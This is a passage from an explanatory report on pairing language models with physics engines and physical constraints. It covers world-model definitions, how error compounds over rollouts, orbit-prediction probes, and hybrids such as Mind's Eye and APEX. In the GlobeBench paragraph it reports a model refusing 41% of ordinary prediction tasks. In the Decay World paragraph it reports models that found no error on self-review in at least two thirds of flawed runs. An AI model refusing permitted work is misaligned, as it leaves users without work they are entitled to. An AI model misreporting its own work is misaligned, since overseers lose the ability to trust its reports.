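# Combining language models with physics simulators and physical constraints, and whether this gives the benefits of a world model

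## Language models, simulators and world models

Researchers combine language models with physics simulators or explicit physical rules, hoping to predict the physical world better than language models can alone. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment (a token), and it writes by picking one, appending it and repeating. Current models are also trained to work through problems at length and to call outside programs. A vision-language model takes images or video as well as text. To act, a model needs a harness, which is ordinary code that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness.

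Nothing in the way a language model generates text guarantees that its answers will be consistent with the laws of motion, though they can be. If asked how high a ball will be one second after being dropped from a height of ten metres, the model may well recall the school formula and correctly answer 5.1 metres.

### One time step of a physics engine

A simulator is any program or network that returns the next state of an environment. The state is the set of facts needed to predict what happens next. For the ball, these are its height $y$ and its velocity $v$. A physics engine is a simulator program that computes how objects move by applying equations of motion in small time steps.

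Take a time step $h$ of 0.1 seconds and start with $y = 10$ and $v = 0$. Gravity gives an acceleration of −9.81 metres per second squared. The engine first updates the velocity and then uses the new velocity to update the height:

$$v' = v + h \cdot (-9.81) = -0.981$$

$$y' = y + h \cdot v' = 10 - 0.0981 = 9.9019$$

The next step starts from the new pair of numbers and gives a height of 9.7057. The *Computation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics, describes this scheme (semi-implicit Euler) as standard in physics simulation.

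After ten steps the engine puts the ball at 4.60 metres instead of the exact 5.10, because it treats the velocity as constant within each step. Steps of 0.01 seconds give 5.05, which cuts the error to a tenth but takes ten times as much computing. The MuJoCo manual calls the time step perhaps the most important setting, because too large a step makes the simulation unstable and too small a step wastes processor time.

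Free fall is easier to simulate than contact. When the ball reaches the floor, the engine has to compute a contact force, and engines do this in different ways. MuJoCo lets bodies sink into each other slightly and pushes them apart, while another family of methods treats contact as perfectly hard. According to the MuJoCo manual, both are approximations to physical reality, each with its own weaknesses.

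### What counts as a world model

Now let someone push the ball upwards with a force $u$ during the step. If the ball has mass $m$, the step becomes a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state:

$$f\big((y, v),\, u\big) = (y + h v',\; v'), \qquad v' = v + h\,(u/m - 9.81)$$

A function of this kind is a world model. When the outcome is uncertain, it returns the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each possible next state $s'$, given the present state $s$ and the action $a$. Applying the function repeatedly to its own output gives a sequence of predicted states, called a rollout. A planner is an algorithm that chooses actions by searching through rollouts.

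Others use the term "world model" differently. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality, and several fields have since adapted it. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) notes that the term is applied to a video generator that produces beautiful but impossible flames, a language model that improvises a game, and an engine that simulates combustion faithfully. It distinguishes renderers, which output pixels, from simulators, which output states, and planners, which output actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense, a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, from a broad one that covers almost any general-purpose simulator. *WorldFoundry* (November 2026) still named the lack of a precise shared definition as an obstacle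 to research on generative world models.

In a sense, every language model is already a world model. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so the transition consists of appending the token. This is formally correct but helps little in predicting the ball's motion, because appending a token works the same way whatever the ball does. Dubois concedes that the transition is trivial and looks instead for an interesting world model in the network's internal activations.

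Here, a world model is a predictor of an environment's next state from its present state and an action, whether a network learned it or a programmer wrote it. By this definition, a physics engine with a scene loaded is a world model of that scene, and any language model connected to the engine has access to one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, states that "Possessing a world model is not the same as using one well." The open question about a hybrid (a system in which a language model works with a simulator or with explicit physical rules) is therefore whether it gets the benefits of a world model.

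### Benefits that a test can measure

Five of the supposed benefits of a world model are concrete enough to test: consistency over many steps, correct counterfactual answers, transfer beyond the training data, better plans, and fewer trials in the real environment.

Consistency is the simplest to check. One compares the rollout with what happened, step by step, and looks for objects that vanish, change mass or pass through the floor. To test transfer, one changes something that the training data held fixed. The ball function passes such a test easily, because a user can simulate a ball on the Moon by changing the gravitational acceleration from 9.81 to 1.62, whereas a learned predictor that has only seen balls fall on Earth has no such number to change.

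A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular episode if something had been different. The *Roadmap* divides answering it into three operations, which are to infer the hidden circumstances of the episode, change one decision, and simulate what follows with everything else held fixed. For example, if a robot had gripped a cup from the other side, the cup's path should change, but its mass and friction should not. A physics engine makes the last two operations easy, because a user can save a state, restore it and rerun it with one action changed. Inferring the hidden circumstances of a real scene is harder. It requires system identification, which means finding the parameters that make the simulator reproduce the observed motion, and the observations may not determine them. In the ball function, mass has no effect when nobody pushes the ball. A video of the ball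 falling freely therefore fits every mass equally well, and that video alone cannot show where the ball would have gone under a push of one newton.

Better plans mean a higher success rate at a task, and fewer trials mean that an agent needs fewer real attempts to reach a given success rate. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee either. A planner searches for the action sequence with the best predicted result, so it tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates. The *Roadmap* treats this as one of three recurring failures in this kind of planning. A model can also be accurate about details that no decision depends on.

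### How errors add up over a rollout

The usual argument for handing the stepping to a simulator is arithmetical. Let $e$ be the probability that a predictor gets a single step wrong. The first step is right with probability $1-e$. If errors at different steps are independent, the first two are both right with probability $(1-e)^2$, and a rollout of $t$ steps is right throughout with probability

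$$P(\text{all } t \text{ steps correct}) = (1-e)^t$$

At 95% accuracy per step, 20 steps leave 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same derivation and adds an upper bound of $\exp(-et)$, so the decay is exponential in the number of steps. At the finer of the two step sizes used for the ball, one second of fall takes 100 steps, and the chance of getting them all right at 95% each is 0.6%. (For a ball in free fall a language model can skip the steps and use the formula. Most scenes with collisions have no such formula.)

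By the same equation, small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer rollouts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for the length at which success falls to a chosen level $s$, which gives $\ln(s)/\ln(1-e)$. Success drops below one half at step 14 when accuracy per step is 95%, at step 69 when it is 99% and at step 693 when it is 99.9%.

All this assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant and that the predictor never recovers from a mistake. These assumptions sometimes hold surprisingly well. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models, all of them old by now, could track a changing state through 5 to 50 operations. When the task was to keep seven variables up to date, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a fitted per-step accuracy of 98.7%, which predicts 52% success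 after 50 operations. The measured success rate was 55%.

Other measurements depart from this pattern, and most show lower reliability than the formula predicts. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's record of its own earlier answers, it made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports an agent that succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. The formula predicts 33% success on tasks about four times as long, but the agent achieved 22.2%. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that reliability can decay much more slowly than the formula implies, because only some 5 to 10% of tokens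 really depend on distant context and reliability therefore depends on a few decision points. The formula is best used as a baseline against which to compare measurements.

It also treats each step as either right or wrong, whereas a predicted height can be off by a centimetre. With quantities like these, each slightly wrong state becomes the input to the next prediction. The predicted states can then drift away from the model's training data, and the error can grow faster than linearly with the number of steps.

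A fixed program avoids the random slips of a language model. Given the same state and action, the engine returns the same next state at step 1 and at step 10,000. But it can be consistently wrong. The half-metre error in the coarse simulation of the ball recurs on every run, and if the equations leave out air resistance, a feather always falls as fast as a stone. The MuJoCo manual mentions a complicated pendulum that quickly diverges under two of the engine's methods for advancing time and conserves energy well under a third. Taking a majority vote over several runs often corrects a language model's stray mistakes, but it doesn't help here because every run repeats the same error. A program can also pass a check and still be wrong.

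### Six ways to join the parts

Existing hybrids divide the work differently.

| Way of joining | Part of the language model | Part of the simulator or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Describes a scene to an engine and reads the result before answering | Runs the scene |
| Fit | Proposes objects, parameters or corrections for an observed scene | Replays the motion, so that mismatches become visible |
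| Write | Writes the simulator as an ordinary program, a "code world model" | The program predicts the next states |
| Look ahead | Proposes or rates actions | Predicts where each action leads before the agent acts |
| Constrain | Produces an answer, plan or design | Rules reject or correct whatever breaks a physical law |
| Train | Learns from simulated examples or rewards | Supplies them, and may be absent afterwards |

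Many systems combine several of these. "Train" differs somewhat from the others because the simulator may be absent when someone uses the model, and any benefit it gave must then be stored in the network's weights.

### What a fair test needs

When a language model solves more problems with a physics engine attached than without one, the engine's predictions may be the reason. The hybrid also processed more text, used more computation and perhaps received facts that the plain model was not given, and any of these could explain the improvement. The common remedy is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. However, removing the simulation also removes the text that described each option.

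*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using agents that do chores in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment. At each of 1,590 decisions, a language model rates four candidate actions, each with a short note attached, and only the note changes between conditions. When the note gave the true outcome of the action, accuracy rose by 8 to 11 percentage points across three models. When it gave the model's own prediction of the outcome, accuracy hardly changed (between −1.2 and +0.1 points). Neutral filler of the same length had no effect either. True outcomes attached to the wrong actions lowered accuracy by about 11 points, which shows that the models were using the notes.

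Over whole episodes, however, one model's success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3% when it used its own predictions, about as much as with true outcomes, even though two thirds of the objects it predicted finding were not there. A note that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier, without predicting anything, recovered 6 of those 9 points, so most of the gain came from the reminder, which an ordinary ablation would not have shown.

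Controls are also needed in training, to tell whether an agent improves because it learns correct predictions or because it gets extra computing. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes agents trained to predict next states from deliberately mismatched examples. They predicted worse but kept much of the improvement at their tasks. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents trained with true targets scored 69.3% and agents with shuffled targets scored 76.0%, a statistical tie, while a control that used the same amount of computing on replayed data gained nothing. In that study, neither extra computing alone nor correct prediction explained the improvement.

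A hybrid should be compared with the language model alone, given comparable information and computing, and with a simulator-based system that contains no language model, such as a planner that searches directly in the engine. The second comparison is easier to overlook. Chen and Chen did not include such a system as a competitor, but they used one, a classical planner, to compute the shortest plan from each state, and they graded the language models against its answers. The planner is optimal on this task by construction, except in the 18 of 548 runs that they dropped because it took too long. But it needs a complete formal description of the household, its objects and its rules. If a language model can supply that description where nobody has written one, this is a real contribution, and a comparison that gives the planner a finished description does not measure it.

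## What models learn of physical laws from sequences alone

The simplest way to use a language model as a world model is to describe a state, an action and the rules, then prompt it for the next state. If this worked reliably, there would be little reason to attach a simulator.

### Language models as text simulators

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested this question with GPT-4. Their dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 state transitions recorded from 31 small text games about everyday and school science. Each state lists a game's objects and their properties, such as an object's temperature or whether a device is on.

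Some changes in these games follow directly from the player's action, and others come from the environment's own dynamics. When a player turns on a sink, its state changes to "on", and a cup standing in it then fills with water. On a sample of 2,954 transitions, GPT-4 correctly predicted at best 77.1% of the direct changes and 49.7% of the environmental changes. When it had to predict both at once, it got at most 59.9% of the non-trivial transitions right. Its errors were concentrated in properties that require arithmetic or scientific knowledge, such as temperature.

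By the error-decay formula, an accuracy of 59.9% per step would fall to 0.599¹⁰, or 0.6%, after ten steps. This figure is calculated rather than measured, because GPT-4 always started from the true previous state. Four of the researchers also did the task by hand and scored 80%, while GPT-4 scored 49%. The gap is hard to interpret because they used the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst and picked transitions so that it would be right about half the time.

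GPT-4 had no training for this task. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a far smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same kind of transitions. The model first learned to imitate worked answers from a larger one. It then learned by reinforcement learning. It wrote several predictions for each transition, a program compared each prediction with the true next state, and training made the better ones more likely. Overall accuracy nearly doubled and came close to GPT-4's.

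| Accuracy | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model after imitation | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, no training on the task | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

GPT-4's 51.6% is below the 59.9% above because the model lists only the differences between two states in this version of the task. Nothing changes in about 59% of the test transitions, and these account for roughly 26 of the 30 points gained, so the small model mostly learned to recognise when an action has no effect. On a different task, predicting what changes on a web page after a click, the same method raised the score from 49.9% to 65.1%. An agent that used these predictions to choose its clicks succeeded at 14.3% of its tasks instead of 12.1%.

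With more training data, a language model can do much better in a closed world. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 40,000 recorded episodes from ALFWorld, the text-based household, and both then predicted more than 99% of next states exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 77% after seeing three examples. To check longer rollouts, Li and colleagues let agents act inside the predicted household and replayed the same actions in the real one. The replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as those of agents that had worked in the real household from the start. In a simulated web shop, the figure was only 67%, because the shop's responses depend on its catalogue, which the model can't deduce from the earlier steps.

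Without such training, the models of 2026 are still unreliable. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 prediction tasks drawn from software, business tools, games, mathematics and dialogue. GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 26.4%, although it refused 41% of the tasks and refusals counted as failures. The models averaged 43.5% when the action changed nothing, but only 5.1% when it also changed objects that it did not name, as with the cup in the sink. The benchmark can't show how much of this drop is due to the spreading effects, because 952 of the 977 tasks of this kind also depend on something that happened more than 40 turns earlier.

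*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of steps. Models received a grid of about 250 cells, exact rules and a list of events, and had to write out the final grid without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right in 95% of cases after one event and in 13% after 64. A constant, independent 5% error rate per event would have left only 4% correct after 64. After 16 events, most of the wrong answers differed from the true grid in at most five cells.

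Grid-Bench includes its rules in the prompt, so it measures how reliably a model applies them. It does not test whether a network can work out a law from examples.

### The inductive bias probe

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also covers tides and thrown stones. A network that predicts orbits well could have learned something like Kepler's ellipses, something like Newton's law, or neither.

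Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a test to find out. It relies on a network's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when the data leave several open. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model, meaning a set of states and a function $\phi$ that assigns a state to every input sequence. For a planet, the state consists of the masses and the relative position and velocity.
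2. Generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, in a different way each time. For the orbits there were 100 datasets of 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on those examples.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and compare their predictions.

A hundred examples don't settle which function produced them, so there is no single right answer to check against. But if the network's bias is towards the candidate world model, its guesses should at least respect the states. When there are finitely many states and the output is yes or no, two numbers express this. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$:

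$$R = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$S = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

$R$ is high when inputs in the same state get the same answer, and $S$ is high when inputs in different states get different answers. A network that always answered "yes" would have a perfect $R$ and an $S$ of zero. Because orbits have continuous states, Vafa and colleagues compared the distances between the network's predictions with the distances between the predictions of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state.

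In the board game Othello, the state is the board, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. On the probe, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for $R$ and 0.62 for $S$, while an identical network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network tended to treat boards that allow the same next moves as if they were the same, and it doesn't need to tell them apart to predict a legal move. But when both networks had to learn which colour had more pieces, the trained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%, so a low score on the probe doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing it can reuse.

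### The orbit predictor and its laws of gravity

For the planetary test, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next one. It did so almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ measures fit: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

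The probe gave a poor result. After fine-tuning, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems it returned a formula in which the force varies with the sine of the reciprocal of another sine, and this makes no physical sense. Another sample gave $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the distance doesn't appear at all. Five samples produced five different formulas.

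The oracle predicted each force from the two known cases with the most similar true states. From its predictions, the same formula search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so too little fine-tuning data or a weak search is unlikely to explain the network's result. The network's internal description of the orbits was evidently a worse starting point than the true state.

### Coordinates, noise and the length of the window

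In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the transformer received its data. They made three changes, each addressing a specific problem.

Dividing the coordinates into bins was one problem. Before training, nothing in a transformer indicates that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, because each token starts as an unrelated list of random numbers. The transformer has to learn the map of space from the data. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that its map was only roughly right, with an $R^2$ of 0.86 between the learned and the true coordinates. A circular orbit appeared in it as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network can't compute the distance $r$ accurately, and so can't compute $1/r^2$ accurately either. The map improves with more data but gets worse with more bins. In a toy version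 with a single coordinate, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times the data to keep the map equally good. Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers removes the problem.

Using continuous coordinates also creates a new problem. A network that outputs a bin number always lands on one of the permitted positions, which corrects small errors a little at each step. Continuous outputs lack this correction, and in long rollouts the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every dataset size. Without noise, they could lose to bins when data were plentiful, which probably explains why Vafa's team had tried both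 and preferred bins.

Even with these two repairs, Newton's law did not appear until Liu and colleagues shortened the attention window, the stretch of past positions that the network can use. Newtonian mechanics needs very little history. If $\vec r_i$ is the position at step $i$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, then approximately

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_i, \qquad \vec a_i = -GM\,\frac{\vec r_i}{|\vec r_i|^3}$$

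where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The last two positions give the velocity, and the only other ingredient is the acceleration $\vec a_i$, which is the gravitational force per unit of mass. A network restricted to two positions has to compute something equivalent to that force. A network with 100 positions has an alternative, which is to fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

Linear probes support this. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, fitted to reproduce some quantity. With a window of two, probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the parameters of the ellipse with about 0.9. With a window of 100, the values were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The ellipse-fitting network also predicted future positions more accurately, since a curve through many points averages out the noise. Choosing between the two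 networks by prediction error alone would therefore have favored the one that fits Kepler's ellipses.

However, this result depends on all the orbits in the experiment having the same value of $GM$. In Vafa's data the mass of the star varied by a factor of ten, and a heavier star bends a planet's path more sharply. Two positions then can't determine the next one, because it takes at least three to see how strongly the path bends. A window of two is justified only if one already knows that $GM$ is constant and that the law depends only on position and velocity.

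### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to this use of fine-tuning as a test. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared two ways of extracting the force from the network, on orbits outside the range of the training data. Estimates from a linear probe on the unchanged network had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so part of the higher correlation came from the network's processing. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and the activations lost some of their information about speed and distance during fine-tuning. On this account, the network had encoded much of the physics, and training it on a narrow set of examples erased some of it.

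Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested their networks on a simulated supernova, which none of the networks had learned to predict well. The linear probe gave a correlation of about 0.2, while fine-tuning gave 0.71 because the fine-tuned network had learned the answer from the test's own examples.

This weakens the claim that orbit predictors contain nothing Newtonian. It doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who had pointed out that several quantities may be readable from a network's activations and that a probe can't show which of them the network uses. The force can be readable from the activations even if the network doesn't use it when learning a new task. Whichever explanation is correct, the failure is a problem for someone who wants to transfer a model by fine-tuning it on a little data.

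### Building the physics into the network

A window of two positions is a mild physical constraint. Stronger ones also work, at least in simple cases. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lemos and colleagues in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data.

There are two main places to put a constraint. One is the training objective. So-called physics-informed neural networks pay a penalty during training whenever their output violates a known equation. This steers what the network learns, but once training is over nothing prevents it from breaking the equation. The other place is the step from one state to the next. *LaWM* (2026) does this for video. From footage of a scene its network infers a Lagrangian $L$, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy, together with any outside force $u$. The next state then follows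 from a discrete form of the Euler–Lagrange equation:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} = u$$

For the falling ball, with mass $m$, height $y$ and velocity $v$, the Lagrangian is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 - 9.81\,m\,y$. Putting this into the equation gives an acceleration of $u/m - 9.81$, the same rule as in the hand-written simulator. Because the equation already relates forces to accelerations, the network only has to learn the energies and forces in the scene. If it gets those wrong, the rollout will still obey the equation but predict the wrong motion.

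*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compares two video predictors. The standard one, V-JEPA 2, repeatedly predicts abstract visual features and translates each prediction into a position and a velocity. The modified one, Physics-JEPA, reads the position and velocity once, from the opening images, then advances them with a learned mechanical model and a standard numerical integrator, much as a physics engine would. Visual prediction errors therefore can't build up, but an error in the initial reading carries through the whole rollout.

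None of these systems contains a language model. Their designer must know which law applies, and they help only where it does. For example, an energy function for a swinging pendulum cannot help predict whether a web shop will accept a voucher.

### Models that have read the textbooks

The orbit transformers trained only on coordinates. A language model's training text contains the law of gravitation many times, along with worked problems and simulation code, and any current model can state the law when asked. An orbit transformer's failure to find the law therefore can't show that language models lack it.

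A network can predict a sequence almost perfectly without learning the law that generated it, so good predictions of familiar motion are weak evidence of how a language model will do on unfamiliar motion. Some of Liu's diagnoses may also apply to language models, which receive numbers as tokens and have attention windows far longer than 100 positions. It is an open question whether these features cause the same problems in a model thousands of times larger.

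Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than the orbit transformer's but still wrong. The test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the results show at most that the models did not connect the numbers to a law they could have recited.

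There is also some evidence that a language model can represent physical quantities internally while it forecasts. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, the recorded positions of three masses joined by springs and had it continue the motion of one of them. As the record grew from 32 to 512 time steps, the model's forecasts improved and some of its activations came to correlate with the system's energy, which was not in the input. In successful forecasts, but not in failed ones, the activations that correlated more strongly with energy also tended to contribute more to the predicted digits. The failed forecasts mostly collapsed to a nearly constant value, so this difference may be due more to the collapse than to physics. Song and colleagues also did not test whether changing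 those activations changes the forecast.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) changes the laws of physics to separate reasoning from recall. In one invented world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer the rules of each world from everyday descriptions of events, state them precisely and make numerical predictions for new cases. A run passed only if the model succeeded at every stage. Six of 15 runs passed in this world, and another 6 of 15 passed in a world that follows Aristotle's mechanics. None passed in Decay World, a more complicated invented world.

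In Decay World, the models almost always got the direction of a change right, but they often calculated its size from the ordinary laws of physics. This is nearly the opposite of the orbit transformer's problem, because here the models have learned the textbook law so well that they apply it where it doesn't hold. When asked to review their own work, they reported no error in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one. A simulator with the altered law written into it would not make this mistake, provided that a person or a model had written the law correctly.

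## Consulting a physics engine before answering

In the most direct hybrid, a physics engine simulates a physical scene before the language model answers a question about it, and the result goes into the model's prompt.

### Mind's Eye and the two baseballs

*Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built around the physics engine MuJoCo. One of its questions asks which of two baseballs falls faster when both are released from rest at the same height and one is heavier. GPT-3 answered that the heavier ball does. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3 correctly wrote that acceleration is force divided by mass, but then wrongly concluded that $mg/m$ is greater than $g$.

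Mind's Eye takes four steps to answer the question:

1. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters turns the question into a MuJoCo scene file. The question gives no masses, so "heavier" becomes a mass of 10 for X and 1 for Y. The last line of the file names the property to report, here acceleration.
2. MuJoCo runs the scene. Nobody pushes the balls, so the force $u$ is zero and the acceleration $u/m - 9.81$ comes to −9.81 for both.
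3. An ordinary program compares the two recorded values and fills in a template, which gives the sentence "X and Y will have the same acceleration."
4. The program adds this sentence to the prompt as a hint, and the large language model completes the answer: both balls land together.

The large model receives a single comparison rather than a trajectory. It has to infer equal landing times from equal accelerations and equal heights.

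Liu, Wei and colleagues tested the system on UTOPIA, their own set of 39 tasks with 100 questions each. The tasks cover motion under a force, friction, free fall, thrown objects, collisions and slopes. Every question compares two objects without giving numbers, so skill at arithmetic doesn't affect the score. The table shows the results for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. A "zero-shot" prompt contained only the question, and a "few-shot" prompt also contained five solved examples.

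| What GPT-3 received | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation result | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| The correct result | 51.9% | 84.2% |
| A result about a different property | 30.4% | 54.3% |
| A false result | 24.6% | 39.6% |

Adding the correct simulation result to the prompt raised accuracy by 27.9 points zero-shot and 46.0 points few-shot. The average gains across six models of different sizes were smaller, at 18.4 and 34.2 points. False results removed almost all of the benefit, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the improvement.

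However, MuJoCo produced both the hints and the answer key, so the two agree whenever the small model sets up the scene correctly, and the test can't reveal an error in the engine's physics. It measures how well the system translates questions and how well the large model reads hints. By that standard, 51.9% is low. In one error that Liu, Wei and colleagues show, the hint listed X as faster after a collision, but the model answered that Y would move faster. A program that compared the two velocities would have avoided such errors, which they found mostly in small models.

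Comparing model sizes shows the same difficulty with reading hints. With the engine, a GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters scored 46.7% few-shot, higher than the 38.2% the 175-billion-parameter version scored without it. But the small model gained only 10.3 points from the engine, while the large one gained 46.0. The engine could make up for missing knowledge of physics, but the model still had to be able to draw a conclusion from a sentence.

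Liu, Wei and colleagues also tested transfer by fine-tuning PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, on one kind of scene at a time and testing it on all six. It scored around 70% on the kind it was trained on and usually below 50% on the others. With Mind's Eye and no fine-tuning, the same model scored between 75% and 85% on all six. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the small model that writes the scene files had trained on 200,000 examples generated from templates for every one of the 39 tasks. Testing on a seventh kind of scene would have shown whether the whole system transfers.

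These scores are out of date. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, already reached 68.6% few-shot without the engine, and any current model can answer the question about the baseballs. It is still unclear whether running a simulation adds anything beyond the benefit of describing the problem precisely. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately on 40 algorithmic tasks. Compared with reasoning in words, accuracy was 31.6 points higher when a language model wrote a program and a computer ran it, but only 0.15 points higher when the model wrote the program and worked out the output itself. These were not physics tasks, but the result suggests that a scene file would help little until something reliable executes it.

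### Supplying numbers during a task

By 2025, language models knew the qualitative rules that GPT-3 had got wrong. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *APEX*, argue that hints like those of Mind's Eye had therefore lost much of their value, and that the remaining weakness was numerical. One of their questions gives an object an initial velocity of 13.15 metres per second and an acceleration of −2.77 metres per second squared along one axis, and asks for its displacement after 9.03 seconds. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the right formula and put in the right numbers:

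$$d = 13.15 \times 9.03 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2.77)(9.03)^2 = 118.74 - 112.93 = 5.81$$

It gave the result as 59.36 metres.

Adding the engine's predictions to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 8% to 96% on straight-line motion, from 44% to 88% on collisions and from 0% to 97% on questions about several moving objects. The predictions included the quantities GPT-4o was asked for, so it had little to do but copy them. A calculator would also have corrected the error above, but Huang and colleagues did not compare APEX with a version of GPT-4o that had a calculator.

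A check on the engine's time step shows that an engine can be the wrong tool when the language model already knows a formula for the problem. On questions about projectiles, the simulation was right 92% of the time with steps of 0.005 seconds but only 48% of the time with steps of 0.01 seconds. GPT-4o scored 88% without an engine because it knew the formula for projectile motion.

APEX also supplies predictions while a model is acting. In one test, GPT-4o steers an agent around moving obstacles. APEX takes two snapshots of the scene a moment apart, and a neural network picks out the pairs of objects whose relation is changing in a way that matters, such as an obstacle closing in on the agent. APEX describes these in words, simulates every available move in MuJoCo, and adds the predicted outcomes to the prompt. GPT-4o then chooses a move. (Other agents decide for themselves when a simulation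 is worth running.)

At medium difficulty, GPT-4o collided with something in every run on its own and in none with APEX. At the hardest level, APEX raised the share of collision-free runs from 0% to 60%. All the reported rates are multiples of 20%, which suggests about five runs per setting, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. In Tetris, the average number of holes left under landed blocks fell from 33.4 to 2.8 with APEX.

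These results show that a language model makes better moves when it is given the outcome of each move. Huang and colleagues compared APEX only with other language models and vision-language models, so the results don't show that the language model is needed. In Tetris, a few lines of code could simulate each placement and pick the one that leaves the fewest holes.

### Trial and error in the simulator

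Mind's Eye and APEX run the simulations and give the language model the results. A harder test is to let the model choose its own experiments and learn from them.

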